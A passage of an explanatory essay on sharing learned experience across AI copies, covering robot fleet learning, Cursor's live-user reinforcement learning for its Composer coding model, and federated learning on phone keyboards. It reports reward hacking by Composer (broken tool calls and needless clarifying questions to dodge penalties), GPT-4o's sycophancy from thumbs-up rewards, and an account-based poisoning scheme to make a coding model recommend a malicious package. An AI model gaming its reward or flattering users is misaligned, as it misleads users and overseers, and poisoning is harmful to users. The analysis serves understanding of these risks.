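The weights also leave out whatever the original had only in its context, but engineers can copy that too, within limits. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for the text so far, and another machine running the same model can load them and continue. In a test with 128,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel, *fabric-lib* measured 16.7 seconds to the first token of the answer on one server, and 17.1 seconds when one server read the text and sent its results to another. An AI accountant could therefore pass a half-finished audit to a second instance almost without delay.

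That works only where the relevant text already exists. A copy that starts work at another firm has no record of which supplier always bills late or which manager must approve refunds. Patel expects such knowledge to matter more once models keep learning on the job. Replacing one AI with another would then be like dismissing an employee with months of experience at the organisation and training a new one from scratch.

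## Pooling experience across a robot fleet: 96 robots, one policy

Engineers can pool the experience that separate copies of a model gain at work by training one set of weights on all their records. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with 96 robots learning to pack phones into boxes. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in about eight hours.

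### Many actors and one learner

Researchers worked out the basic method on video games. A policy that learns by reinforcement has to play to improve, and a single copy gathers experience slowly. Each moment of its game also closely resembles the one before, which can make training unstable. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran up to 16 copies side by side on one computer, each in its own copy of an Atari game. Each copy computed an update from its own play and applied it to a shared set of weights without waiting for the others, whereas the copies in Hinton's scheme average their changes. Sixteen copies using the best of the methods, called A3C, reached a set score 12.5 times faster than one copy, averaged over seven games.

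*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) separated playing from learning. Copies of the agent, called "actors", played and sent a record of what they saw, did and scored to a central learner, which computed all the updates. Each actor fetched the latest weights before starting its next stretch of play. In the fastest set-up, 500 processor cores and one GPU handled 250,000 frames of video a second. The method also trained a single network on 30 tasks, and practice on some of them helped with others.

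The learner doesn't stop while the actors play, so by the time a record arrives, the version that produced it is out of date. It may be full of actions that the current version would rarely take. The learner in IMPALA corrects for this by giving each recorded action a weight:

$$\rho = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\mu(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the old version takes action $a$ in situation $x$, $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the same probability for the current version, and $\bar\rho$ is a cap. If the old version took an action half the time and the current one takes it a tenth of the time, the action gets a weight of one fifth. The cap prevents an action that the old version rarely took from getting an enormous weight, but it also means that the learner evaluates a policy somewhere between the old version and the current one.

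Another remedy is to keep the delay short, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five, its system for playing the team game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the staleness of data as $M-N$, where $N$ is the version of the policy that produced the data and $M$ is the version the learner is now working on. In tests on the early part of training, stale data slowed learning significantly. At first, each worker sent its data only after finishing a whole game, but in the final system workers sent data after every 256 steps.

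Google researchers applied the pattern to physical robots in 2016. Yu and colleagues cite two of these projects. One showed that several robots could learn together without waiting for each other, and the other trained a single shared policy that worked from camera images. Later fleets learned to grasp objects and, according to *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), to sort waste in office buildings. The grasping systems learned short movements largely from scratch, whereas the 2026 studies start from large pretrained models and give them tasks that take several minutes.

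### How the fleet learned to pack a phone

The 96-robot study used AgiBot G2s, which have two arms, a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into the next second of movement. To pack a phone, a robot had to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and the phone into a box and close the lid, which took two to three minutes. The researchers also tested flower arranging, T-shirt folding, phone charging and stool assembly, with smaller fleets. They trained a separate policy for each task.

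Collective Experience Learning, Yu and colleagues' method, begins after people have taught the robots and uses no further demonstrations or corrections. After training on human demonstrations alone, the policy packed 1.7% of the phones correctly. Operators then watched the robots work and took control when one needed correcting, and training on these corrections raised success to 79.2%. Across the five tasks, the corrections raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the fleet's own experience later raised it to 97.3%. Human corrections therefore produced most of the gain in percentage points, but the fleet's experience eliminated 86% of the remaining failures.

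Each robot attempts the task on its own. A person then marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene. Records of successful attempts go into a shared store, which drops the oldest ones as new ones arrive. The software uses failures only to help choose which successes the policy should practise, so the policy never trains on the movements of a failed attempt.

To make that choice, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds from just before the failed attempt ended. It leaves out the last third of a second, when the task may already have gone wrong. It turns each frame into a list of numbers, $z$, which summarises the camera images and the positions of the joints. Then it searches each successful attempt for the stretch that most resembles the clip, by finding the smallest average distance between paired frames:

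$$c=\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left\lVert z^{\text{fail}}_{i}-z^{\text{success}}_{p_i}\right\rVert,\qquad p_i-p_{i-1}\in\{1,2\}$$

$M$ is the number of frames in the clip, and $p_i$ is the frame of the successful attempt that the software pairs with frame $i$ of the clip. The condition on the right keeps the frames in order but lets the successful robot move at anything from half the clip's speed to the same speed. The search can use a failure on one robot to find a success on another. In one example, a lid toppled while the left arm was adjusting its angle, and the search found parts of other attempts in which the lid went on properly.

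The ten closest matches, with an extra second on either side, then get more practice. Every one-second piece of a successful attempt has a weight $w$, and training draws pieces in proportion to their weights. New pieces start at 0.5. After each search, the software updates every piece:

$$w \leftarrow 0.88\,w + s$$

where $s$ is the share of the piece that lies inside one of the matches. A piece that no failure brings up keeps 28% of its weight after ten searches. One that every search picked out in full would approach $1/(1-0.88)$, or about 8.3. The policy then trains to reproduce the movements in the pieces drawn.

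The fleet gets a new version of the policy after every 500 training steps. The policy runs on cloud servers, which receive images from the robots and send back movement commands, so updating the fleet means loading new weights on those servers.

### Why the failures matter

Yu and colleagues give a simplified mathematical argument for concentrating on failures. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and step $k$ fails in a fraction $\phi_k$ of the attempts that reach it. The probability of completing the whole task is

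$$J=\prod_k (1-\phi_k)$$

In this model, a little training on a successful example of step $k$ raises $J$ by an amount proportional to $\phi_k^2$. An example from a step that fails 20% of the time therefore raises $J$ 16 times as much as one from a step that fails 5% of the time. This assumes that training on one step doesn't interfere with the others, which is not guaranteed.

An experiment with 16 robots packing phones supports the idea. The full method raised the policy's score from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search and drew equally from all the successes, the score instead fell to 64.2%. Leaving out the extra second on either side of each match was worse still, at 57.5%.

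How often the fleet received a new version also seemed to matter. Updating every 100 training steps gave 75.0%, and every 1,500 steps gave 80.0%. Robots that are rarely updated keep using an old version, but very frequent updates may leave too little time to gather experience with each version. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the gap between 80.0% and 86.7% could be chance. The larger gap between 75.0% and 86.7% is stronger evidence against updating too often.

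Outdated experience is probably less harmful here than in the game-playing systems, because the policy imitates movements that worked. A movement that put the lid on properly is still a good example if an older version produced it. That helps because the robots can't send their experience in short fragments as OpenAI's workers did. An attempt has to end before it can be classed as a success or a failure.

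### Results by fleet size

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The robots worked alone and had to complete every step in order. In most tasks, standing idle for more than eight seconds counted as a failure.

| Task | Before fleet learning | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 98.3% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% (16 robots) |
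| T-shirt folding | 85.8% | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | not tested | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packing | 79.2% | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 98.3% (96 robots) |

Small fleets sometimes made the policy worse. Eight robots reduced its performance at stool assembly and phone packing, and two robots reduced success at phone charging from 60.0% to 40.0%. The smallest fleet also did worse than the starting policy at flower arranging and T-shirt folding, but only by two or three trials in 120. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures.

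For phone packing, the number of failures in 120 trials fell from 35 with eight robots to 16 with sixteen, 9 with thirty-two and 6 with sixty-four. Each doubling removed between a third and a little over half of the remaining failures. With 96 robots there were only 2, although the difference between 6 and 2 could be chance. If the task's ten steps were independent and equally hard, the improvement from 79.2% to 98.3% would mean each step's failure rate fell from 2.3% to about 0.17%. Long tasks need this reliability because one failed step ruins the whole attempt.

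The study can't separate the effect of having more robots from the effect of having more experience. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots made roughly six times as many attempts as 16. Larger fleets could also store more successes, because every four robots shared a training process that kept up to 350,000 frames of successful attempts, or about 100 attempts at packing a phone. An eight-robot fleet could therefore draw on about 200 successful attempts and the full fleet on 2,400. Perhaps 16 robots with a larger store would do as well after practising for six days, in which case the advantage of the larger fleet would be that it needed only one day.

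There is some evidence that variety matters too. In the earlier stage with human corrections, training on corrections from a single robot cut success at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7% on the test robots, whereas corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0%. The drop suggests that the policy had adapted to one machine and one operator. With corrections from 16 robots, however, success was back at 63.3%, possibly because people could not supervise so many robots well.

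The final policies did better on all five tasks than people operating the same robots remotely. The six operators averaged 75.0% at phone packing, but their scores ranged from 25% to 95%, so the best operator came close to the 96-robot policy. Because the operators worked remotely, their scores are weak evidence of how well people pack phones with their own hands.

On phone packing, a single robot with human help came surprisingly close to a mid-sized fleet of 16. The researchers tried RLT, in which one robot learns by reinforcement while an operator corrects it. It reached 85.0% after about 40 complete attempts. The fleet reached 86.7% without corrections, and at the pace of the 96-robot run it would make about 1,600 attempts in a day. On phone charging, the fleet did much better than RLT, reaching 97.5% against 75.8%. A human correction can evidently teach a robot as much as many unaided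 attempts, but people can give only a limited number of corrections.

### Fleets that learn from corrections

In two other studies from 2026, people were on hand to take control of the robots throughout training. Like the 96-robot study, both involved AgiBot staff and used the company's robots.

In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for three kinds of task: restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Ten robots uploaded their attempts, including any corrections, and a central learner sent back new weights. Delivery typically took a few seconds to tens of seconds, and each robot switched to new weights only between attempts. After three hours, the policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials, depending on the kind of task.

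*SOP* compares fleet sizes only on grocery restocking, with one, two and four robots. After three hours, their success rates were 80.5%, 88.7% and 92.5%. One robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80%, two took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7. Four robots were therefore only 2.4 times as fast as one and used 65% more robot time in total, although Pan and colleagues describe the scaling as near-linear. By comparison, four of Mnih and colleagues' game-playing copies were 3.7 times as fast as one.

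*SOP* also compared practice using the current policy with additional human demonstrations. A weaker version of the model succeeded at grocery restocking about 57% of the time. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised this to 61%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it to 80%. Much of what demonstrators show a policy is of little use because they can't foresee which mistakes it will make, but a fleet running the policy finds those mistakes as it works.

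Wang and colleagues used 16 robots to train one policy for eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each took three to five minutes. The method makes more use of failed attempts than Collective Experience Learning does. A second network learns to predict, from any point in an attempt, how likely the robot is to succeed. The policy becomes more likely to repeat movements that raise this predicted chance, so it can learn from the good parts of an attempt that failed later on. Before the fleet started work, the policy had trained in this way on 652.5 hours of robot data, about a third of it from failures.

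Four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours, raised the average score from 88% to 95%. On the four long tasks, it rose from 79% to 91%. These figures are not comparable with the 98.3% for phone packing, because Wang and colleagues scored each step of the long tasks separately and gave half marks for a step that needed a second try. If a task had seven independent steps and each succeeded 91% of the time, a robot would complete all seven in 52% of its attempts.

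In an eight-hour run, a finished attempt typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new version of the policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. An attempt at a long task lasted several minutes, so most of the lag between a robot's version and the learner's probably came from waiting for the attempt to end.

Training one policy for several tasks can cause interference between them, but the 96-robot study avoided this. To reduce the risk, Pan and colleagues gave every task an equal share of the training and mixed old demonstrations with new experience. Wang and colleagues drew about half of each batch from the older data and froze the part of the policy that processes images and language while the fleet was practising. Scores on the grocery tasks stayed high as the long tasks improved. But these runs lasted only a few hours, and Pan and colleagues list learning new skills without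 catastrophic forgetting as an open question.

### Breakdowns and human labour

Physical robots break down, and a larger fleet has more breakdowns. During the 96-robot run, Yu and colleagues recorded 30 faults on 22 robots, with causes that included flat batteries, lost network connections and computers that ran out of memory. Some robot or group of robots failed every 22 minutes on average. If every fault forced the whole system to restart, the share of time left for practice would be

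$$A=\frac{1}{1+N\lambda t}$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $\lambda$ is the rate of faults per robot and $t$ is the length of a restart. With the measured rate of 0.0288 faults an hour and restarts of ten minutes, $A$ is 68.5% for 96 robots and 16.9% for 1,024. The researchers' software restarted only the robot that had failed, and faults cost the fleet just 1.3% of its time.

Making the robots wait for each other would have been worse. Half of the attempts took longer than 3.2 minutes, but the typical time ranged from 0.6 minutes on one robot to 4.2 on another. When the researchers replayed the day's records under a rule that every robot had to finish an attempt before the policy could change, the fleet completed only a third as many attempts.

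The fleet made 9,834 attempts that day, about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. People had to judge each one and put the objects back. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving, and since faults explain little of the idle time, much of it was probably spent waiting for people. This work can't be copied the way weights can. Collecting experience is easier with software agents, because programs take little effort to reset and users constantly supply new tasks.

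The method also depends on the robots being alike. The two test robots were new to the policy, but they were the same model as the robots that had trained it, with the same arms and cameras. Yu and colleagues leave mixed fleets to future work. A success on one model might be of little help to another, because a different robot might need different movements to put the same lid on the same box, and the search matches joint positions as well as images.

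## Learning from live users: Cursor's coding model

During the 96-robot run, people had to judge every attempt and put the phones back. A company whose model works for paying customers gets much of this labour free, because the customers set the tasks and react to the results. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, used its customers' reactions to retrain its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which announced the purchase in August (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that the product is now called Grok Build.

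### A new version every five hours

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code when a programmer asks for a change. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the person using it. A model can also sometimes detect that its environment is fake, as the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Learning from live use avoids both problems because the user and the environment are real.

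At the start of each cycle, Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version. The company collects billions of tokens of these exchanges and converts the responses into rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't give the full formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. The training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Engineers test the new version, using the company's own CursorBench among other tests, to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important. If it passes, it goes live for users who let Cursor choose the model (a setting called Auto), and their responses feed the next cycle.

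Copying the weights probably takes very little of the five hours. Composer 2 and its successor are built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is about the size of Kimi K2, and Moonshot could update Kimi K2 in about 20 seconds. Most of the time must go on collecting responses, training and testing.

### Why old records mislead

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

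$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

To raise the average reward, $J$, the training program estimates which direction to move the weights, $\theta$:

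$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes suggestion $a$ when the code is in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. Each accepted suggestion changes the weights to make similar suggestions more likely, and each rejected one changes them to make similar suggestions less likely. The formula averages over suggestions from the version being trained, so the data has to be on-policy, and every change to the weights requires new data. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data from it.

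Old records can mislead training. Suppose Composer asks a clarifying question in 5% of exchanges, and users respond well because the questions are rare. Training on these records encourages more questions, and repeated training on them might push the rate to 50%, although no user has yet tried a version that asks that often. Fresh records would soon contain complaints. Correction factors like those in IMPALA can make old records more usable, but they can't show how users would react to behaviour they haven't seen.

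Even fresh data is noisy. The simplified Tab reward is 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion and −0.25 when they don't. A suggestion that users accept 30% of the time is therefore worth showing, but its average reward is only 0.05. It would take about 340 similar suggestions for that average to be two standard errors above zero. This is why Cursor needs such large batches, and why a product with few users would struggle to copy the method.

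### What the gains amount to

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Tab had probably learned mainly when to show nothing, which was the purpose of the reward.

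Cursor ran A/B tests for Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The table lists the reported changes and shows the effect of each on a plausible starting value. The starting values are invented because Jackson and colleagues don't report the real ones, and the calculation assumes the percentages are relative changes.

| Measure | Reported change | If the old value was | The new value would be |
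|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% | 80% | 81.8% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | 20 seconds | 17.9 seconds |

An individual programmer might notice the shorter wait but probably wouldn't notice three fewer complaints per thousand messages. On these assumptions, a standard test would need about 8,000 edits in each group to reliably detect the change in how many edits stay in the code, and about 150,000 messages to detect the drop in complaints. Cursor has enough traffic for that, so the effects could well be real, but the company published no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures can also mislead, because an edit can stay in the code when nobody has checked it, and users may complain less simply because the answers come sooner.

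Cursor also did not report how many cycles the improvement took, which matters more than its size. Twenty-two successive reductions of 3.13% would halve the rate of dissatisfied messages. That would take less than five days at one reduction per cycle, but nearly two years at one per month.

### Broken commands and needless questions

Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Composer did this at least twice.

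To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in a set format, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer was never penalized for one. As a result, it learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This could happen without any planning. Genuine attempts at hard tasks often drew penalties, which made them less likely, so broken calls made up a growing share of Composer's responses to those tasks. Using Tab's simplified numbers, an attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, while a discarded one counts as zero. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

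Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to a vague request, so Cursor couldn't penalise them all. But a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse option, however often Composer did it. Without a fix, the share of replies containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

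### Do live users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, which turns each attempted hack into a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better "by definition".

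Neither of Cursor's cases fits this argument very well. Users must have seen the broken tool calls fail, but the system discarded those examples, so the reward never reflected their annoyance. Engineers noticed the needless questions because they were tracking how often Composer edited code. Users can expose a hack only if the company records their objections and somebody looks at them.

OpenAI had a worse experience when it used user feedback to train GPT-4o. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial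 on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release failed too. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. An A/B test was unlikely to correct errors caused by the thumbs-up reward, since both measured whether people liked the answers.

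Live use did expose the fault quickly, which supports part of Cursor's case. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault reached a great many people before it was fixed. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, long enough for 24 of Cursor's cycles. Fast cycles would allow a faster repair, but they could also let a fault build up in steps too small for any one comparison to detect. Testing each new version against one from several weeks earlier would help catch this gradual change.

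Programmers are probably better judges of code than people are of advice about their own lives, because they are unlikely to approve of code that doesn't run. Cursor's argument is strongest for faults like this. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it wouldn't be penalized for a security hole that nobody finds for six months, and the user may even respond positively to the edit.

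### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expected feedback to become rarer as agents took on longer jobs and users returned only every few hours. They also expected it to become more informative, because users would be judging finished work. But a task that takes longer than a training cycle produces a record that is already out of date when it arrives, as long attempts did in the robot studies.

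Cursor's later models seem to depend more on simulation. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The company also gave the model written hints during training, such as a list of better tools after a wrong tool call. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes that model's gains to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours, and does not mention live updates.

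Experience from users still goes into these models by a slower route. Cursor built Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in 2026, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers and agents work. The training set also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, one of the tests meant to stop a bad version of Composer from going live.

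Other developers can try the simpler form of the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version for Continue, an open-source coding assistant. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. A good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejected if the user takes more than ten seconds to read it.

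### Whose experience goes into the pool

If the fifty AI accountants from the first section ran on a model that learned from all its customers, the finance director's corrections could help thousands of other firms. But the invoices show what each supplier charges, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a competitor using the same model might see those prices. Many businesses will accept an AI service only if the contract or the settings keep their data out of training.

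In its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor promises not to train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode. If the mode is off, the company may train on their code, prompts and editing actions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such terms, found the same wording in the September 2026 version. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. More than half of users had Privacy Mode on, according to an older version of the company's security page that a user quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

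Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on the prompts, suggestions and surrounding code of people with individual Copilot plans unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Its agreements with business customers prohibit it from training on their data. GitHub doesn't train on the private code it stores, but it may use pieces of that code that an individual user's Copilot session picks up.

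Anthropic lets users of its consumer plans switch off training on their chats and coding sessions, and has separate terms for its business products. Switching it off doesn't affect models already trained on that data. There is no way to remove one customer's contribution from a model's weights that is as simple as the finance director deleting a note from a memory store.

These limits make the pool smaller and less representative. A model that learns from live use will adapt to the habits of individual programmers who left the setting on, and will learn less about how large companies work. Cursor has considered tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which might persuade some of them to let a private version learn from their staff. Developers can also compute updates on customers' devices and collect only the updates, as makers of phone keyboards do.

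Some users may also supply bad data on purpose. Someone who wanted Composer to recommend a malicious software package could open many accounts, accept every edit that used the package and complain about the alternatives. If a cycle covered 200,000 exchanges, 2,000 fake ones would be 1% of the total and would have little effect on common tasks. But if only a hundred genuine exchanges involved the kind of task the package was for, the attacker would supply about 95% of the feedback on it. General tests of coding ability would probably not reveal the change. Limiting how much any one account can influence an update would make the attack harder, though an attacker with enough accounts could still get around the limit.

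## Averaging updates from many separate learners: phone keyboards and distributed training

Federated learning trains one shared model on data from many separate devices. In the original method, each device computes an update from its own data and sends only that update to a server, which averages the updates it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because people type passwords and private messages that they wouldn't want a company to collect. Google later adopted it for its phone keyboard, Gboard. DiLoCo, a closely related method, trains a single language model at several distant sites.

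### A keyboard that learns on phones

McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds. The server picks some of the available phones and sends them the current weights. Each phone trains the model on its own examples for a while and returns the result. The server then averages the results, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

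Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the weights phone $k$ has at the end of round $t$, $n_k is its number of examples, and $n$ is the total for all $K$ phones in the round. If every phone takes one training step on all its data, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their gradients. A gradient gives the slope of the loss, the measure of the model's error, with respect to each weight. Letting phones take many steps per round reduces the number of rounds needed, which matters because phones upload slowly and are often offline.

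Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, trained the network that suggests the next word in Gboard. It had only 1.4 million weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A phone could take part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Each round needed updates from 100 to 500 phones, and a phone processed about 400 sentences on average. Training took 3,000 rounds over four or five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports that this was about seven times slower than training the same model in a data centre. Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of a typical round, so the server selected 30% more phones than it needed.

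Hard and colleagues compared the result with Gboard's older word-frequency model and with an identical network trained on Google's servers. The table shows how often the top suggestion was right.

| Model | On text logged by Google | On text stored on phones | In live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 13.0% | 12.5% | 5.24% |
| Network trained on servers | 16.5% | 15.0% | 5.76% |
| Network trained on phones | 16.4% | 15.8% | 5.82% |

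Most of the gain over the older model came from using a neural network. The smaller advantage of training on phones probably came from better data. The server version learned from 7.5 billion snippets that some users had agreed to share, but these were short and came only from Google's own apps. The phones had full messages from every app, and the network trained on phones did at least as well with less than a tenth as many sentences.

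The updates were much larger than the text behind them. If the sentences averaged 4.1 words, as in Google's logs, 400 of them would take up about 10 kilobytes. An update to 1.4 million weights takes up 1.4 megabytes even at one byte per weight. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that an update can be larger than the raw data, and they compress updates to save bandwidth. This difference in size illustrates the objection to measuring shared knowledge by the size of the weights.

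### When averaging goes wrong

A model with a single weight, $w$, shows how averaging can fail. Suppose learner A's data gives it a loss of $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. Learner B's loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 9(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at $w=10$ and rises nine times as steeply on either side. If the learners average their gradients at every step, $w$ settles where the two slopes cancel:

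$$w+9(w-10)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; w=9,\qquad \text{joint loss}=\tfrac12\cdot 81+\tfrac12\cdot 9\cdot 1=45$$

If each learner instead trains until it has finished, A ends at 0 and B at 10. Their average is 5:

$$\text{joint loss}=\tfrac12\cdot 25+\tfrac12\cdot 9\cdot 25=125$$

The finished weights show where each loss is lowest but not how quickly it rises, so the average treats A and B as equally important. More rounds don't help, because from 5 the learners simply return to 0 and 10. Between these extremes, the result depends on how long they train alone. With a step size of 0.1, repeated rounds settle at these values:

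| Steps alone in each round | Final $w$ | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 45 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 63 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 113 |
| Until finished | 5.0 | 125 |

Researchers call this movement towards separate optima "client drift". It happens because the learners have different data, as a teenager's phone and a lawyer's phone would.

McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case with pictures of handwritten digits. They divided the pictures among 100 simulated phones, either at random or so that most phones had only two of the ten digits. In each round, ten phones trained a small image network. The table gives the number of rounds the network needed to reach 99% accuracy.

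| Steps alone in each round | Digits mixed at random | Mostly two digits per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equivalent to averaging gradients) | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 34 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

The longest local training cut the number of rounds 35-fold with mixed digits but less than threefold with separated digits, where taking five steps at a time was worse than taking one. The number of steps isn't the only difference, because the five-step runs used all of a phone's pictures in every step, whereas the longer runs used batches of ten. Even so, averaging worked better than the one-weight example would suggest. A network with over a million weights has many good solutions, and there may be one near the average that works for every phone.

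Uneven data can even help. In another test, each simulated phone held the lines of one Shakespeare character, and FedAvg needed 41 rounds, compared with 3,906 for gradient averaging. McMahan and colleagues suspect that long local training was worthwhile because some characters had many lines. But when the phones trained on their lines too many times between averages, progress could stall or reverse.

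The starting weights mattered too. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read digits, each on a separate sample of 600 pictures. The average of the two networks did better on the full set of pictures than either network alone if they began from the same random weights, but far worse than both if they began from different ones. Two networks can learn the same skill with their units in a different order, in which case averaging combines weights with unrelated functions.

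*SCAFFOLD*, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), corrects for drift. Each learner keeps an estimate of its own usual gradient and receives an estimate of everyone's average gradient. At every local step, it subtracts the first from its current gradient and adds the second. In the one-weight example at $w=9$, A's gradient is 9, B's is −9 and the average is 0. After the correction neither learner moves, so they stay at the best joint value however long they train alone. The method probably doesn't suit phones well, because a phone that takes part only a few times has an out-of-date estimate or none.

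### Hiding each phone's contribution

An update can reveal what a user typed even if the text never leaves the phone. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the type of model that Gboard used and recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed, and often the sentences too. In the simplest language models, the weights tied to a word change only if the word appears in the training text, so the changed weights show which words the text contained.

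Google's first defence was secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose two phones have updates of 5 and 2 and agree on a secret random number, 71. The first phone adds it and sends 76, while the second subtracts it and sends −69. The server can't work out either update from one message, but the two messages add up to 7, the sum of the updates. In the full protocol, every phone shares secrets with others, and extra steps let the server recover the sum when some phones drop out. The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, which limited a group to hundreds of phones in 2019.

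Even a perfectly hidden sum can produce a model that has memorised somebody's address. Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one phone. If $D$ is the full set of phones and $D'$ is the same set without one phone's data, a training method $M$ must satisfy

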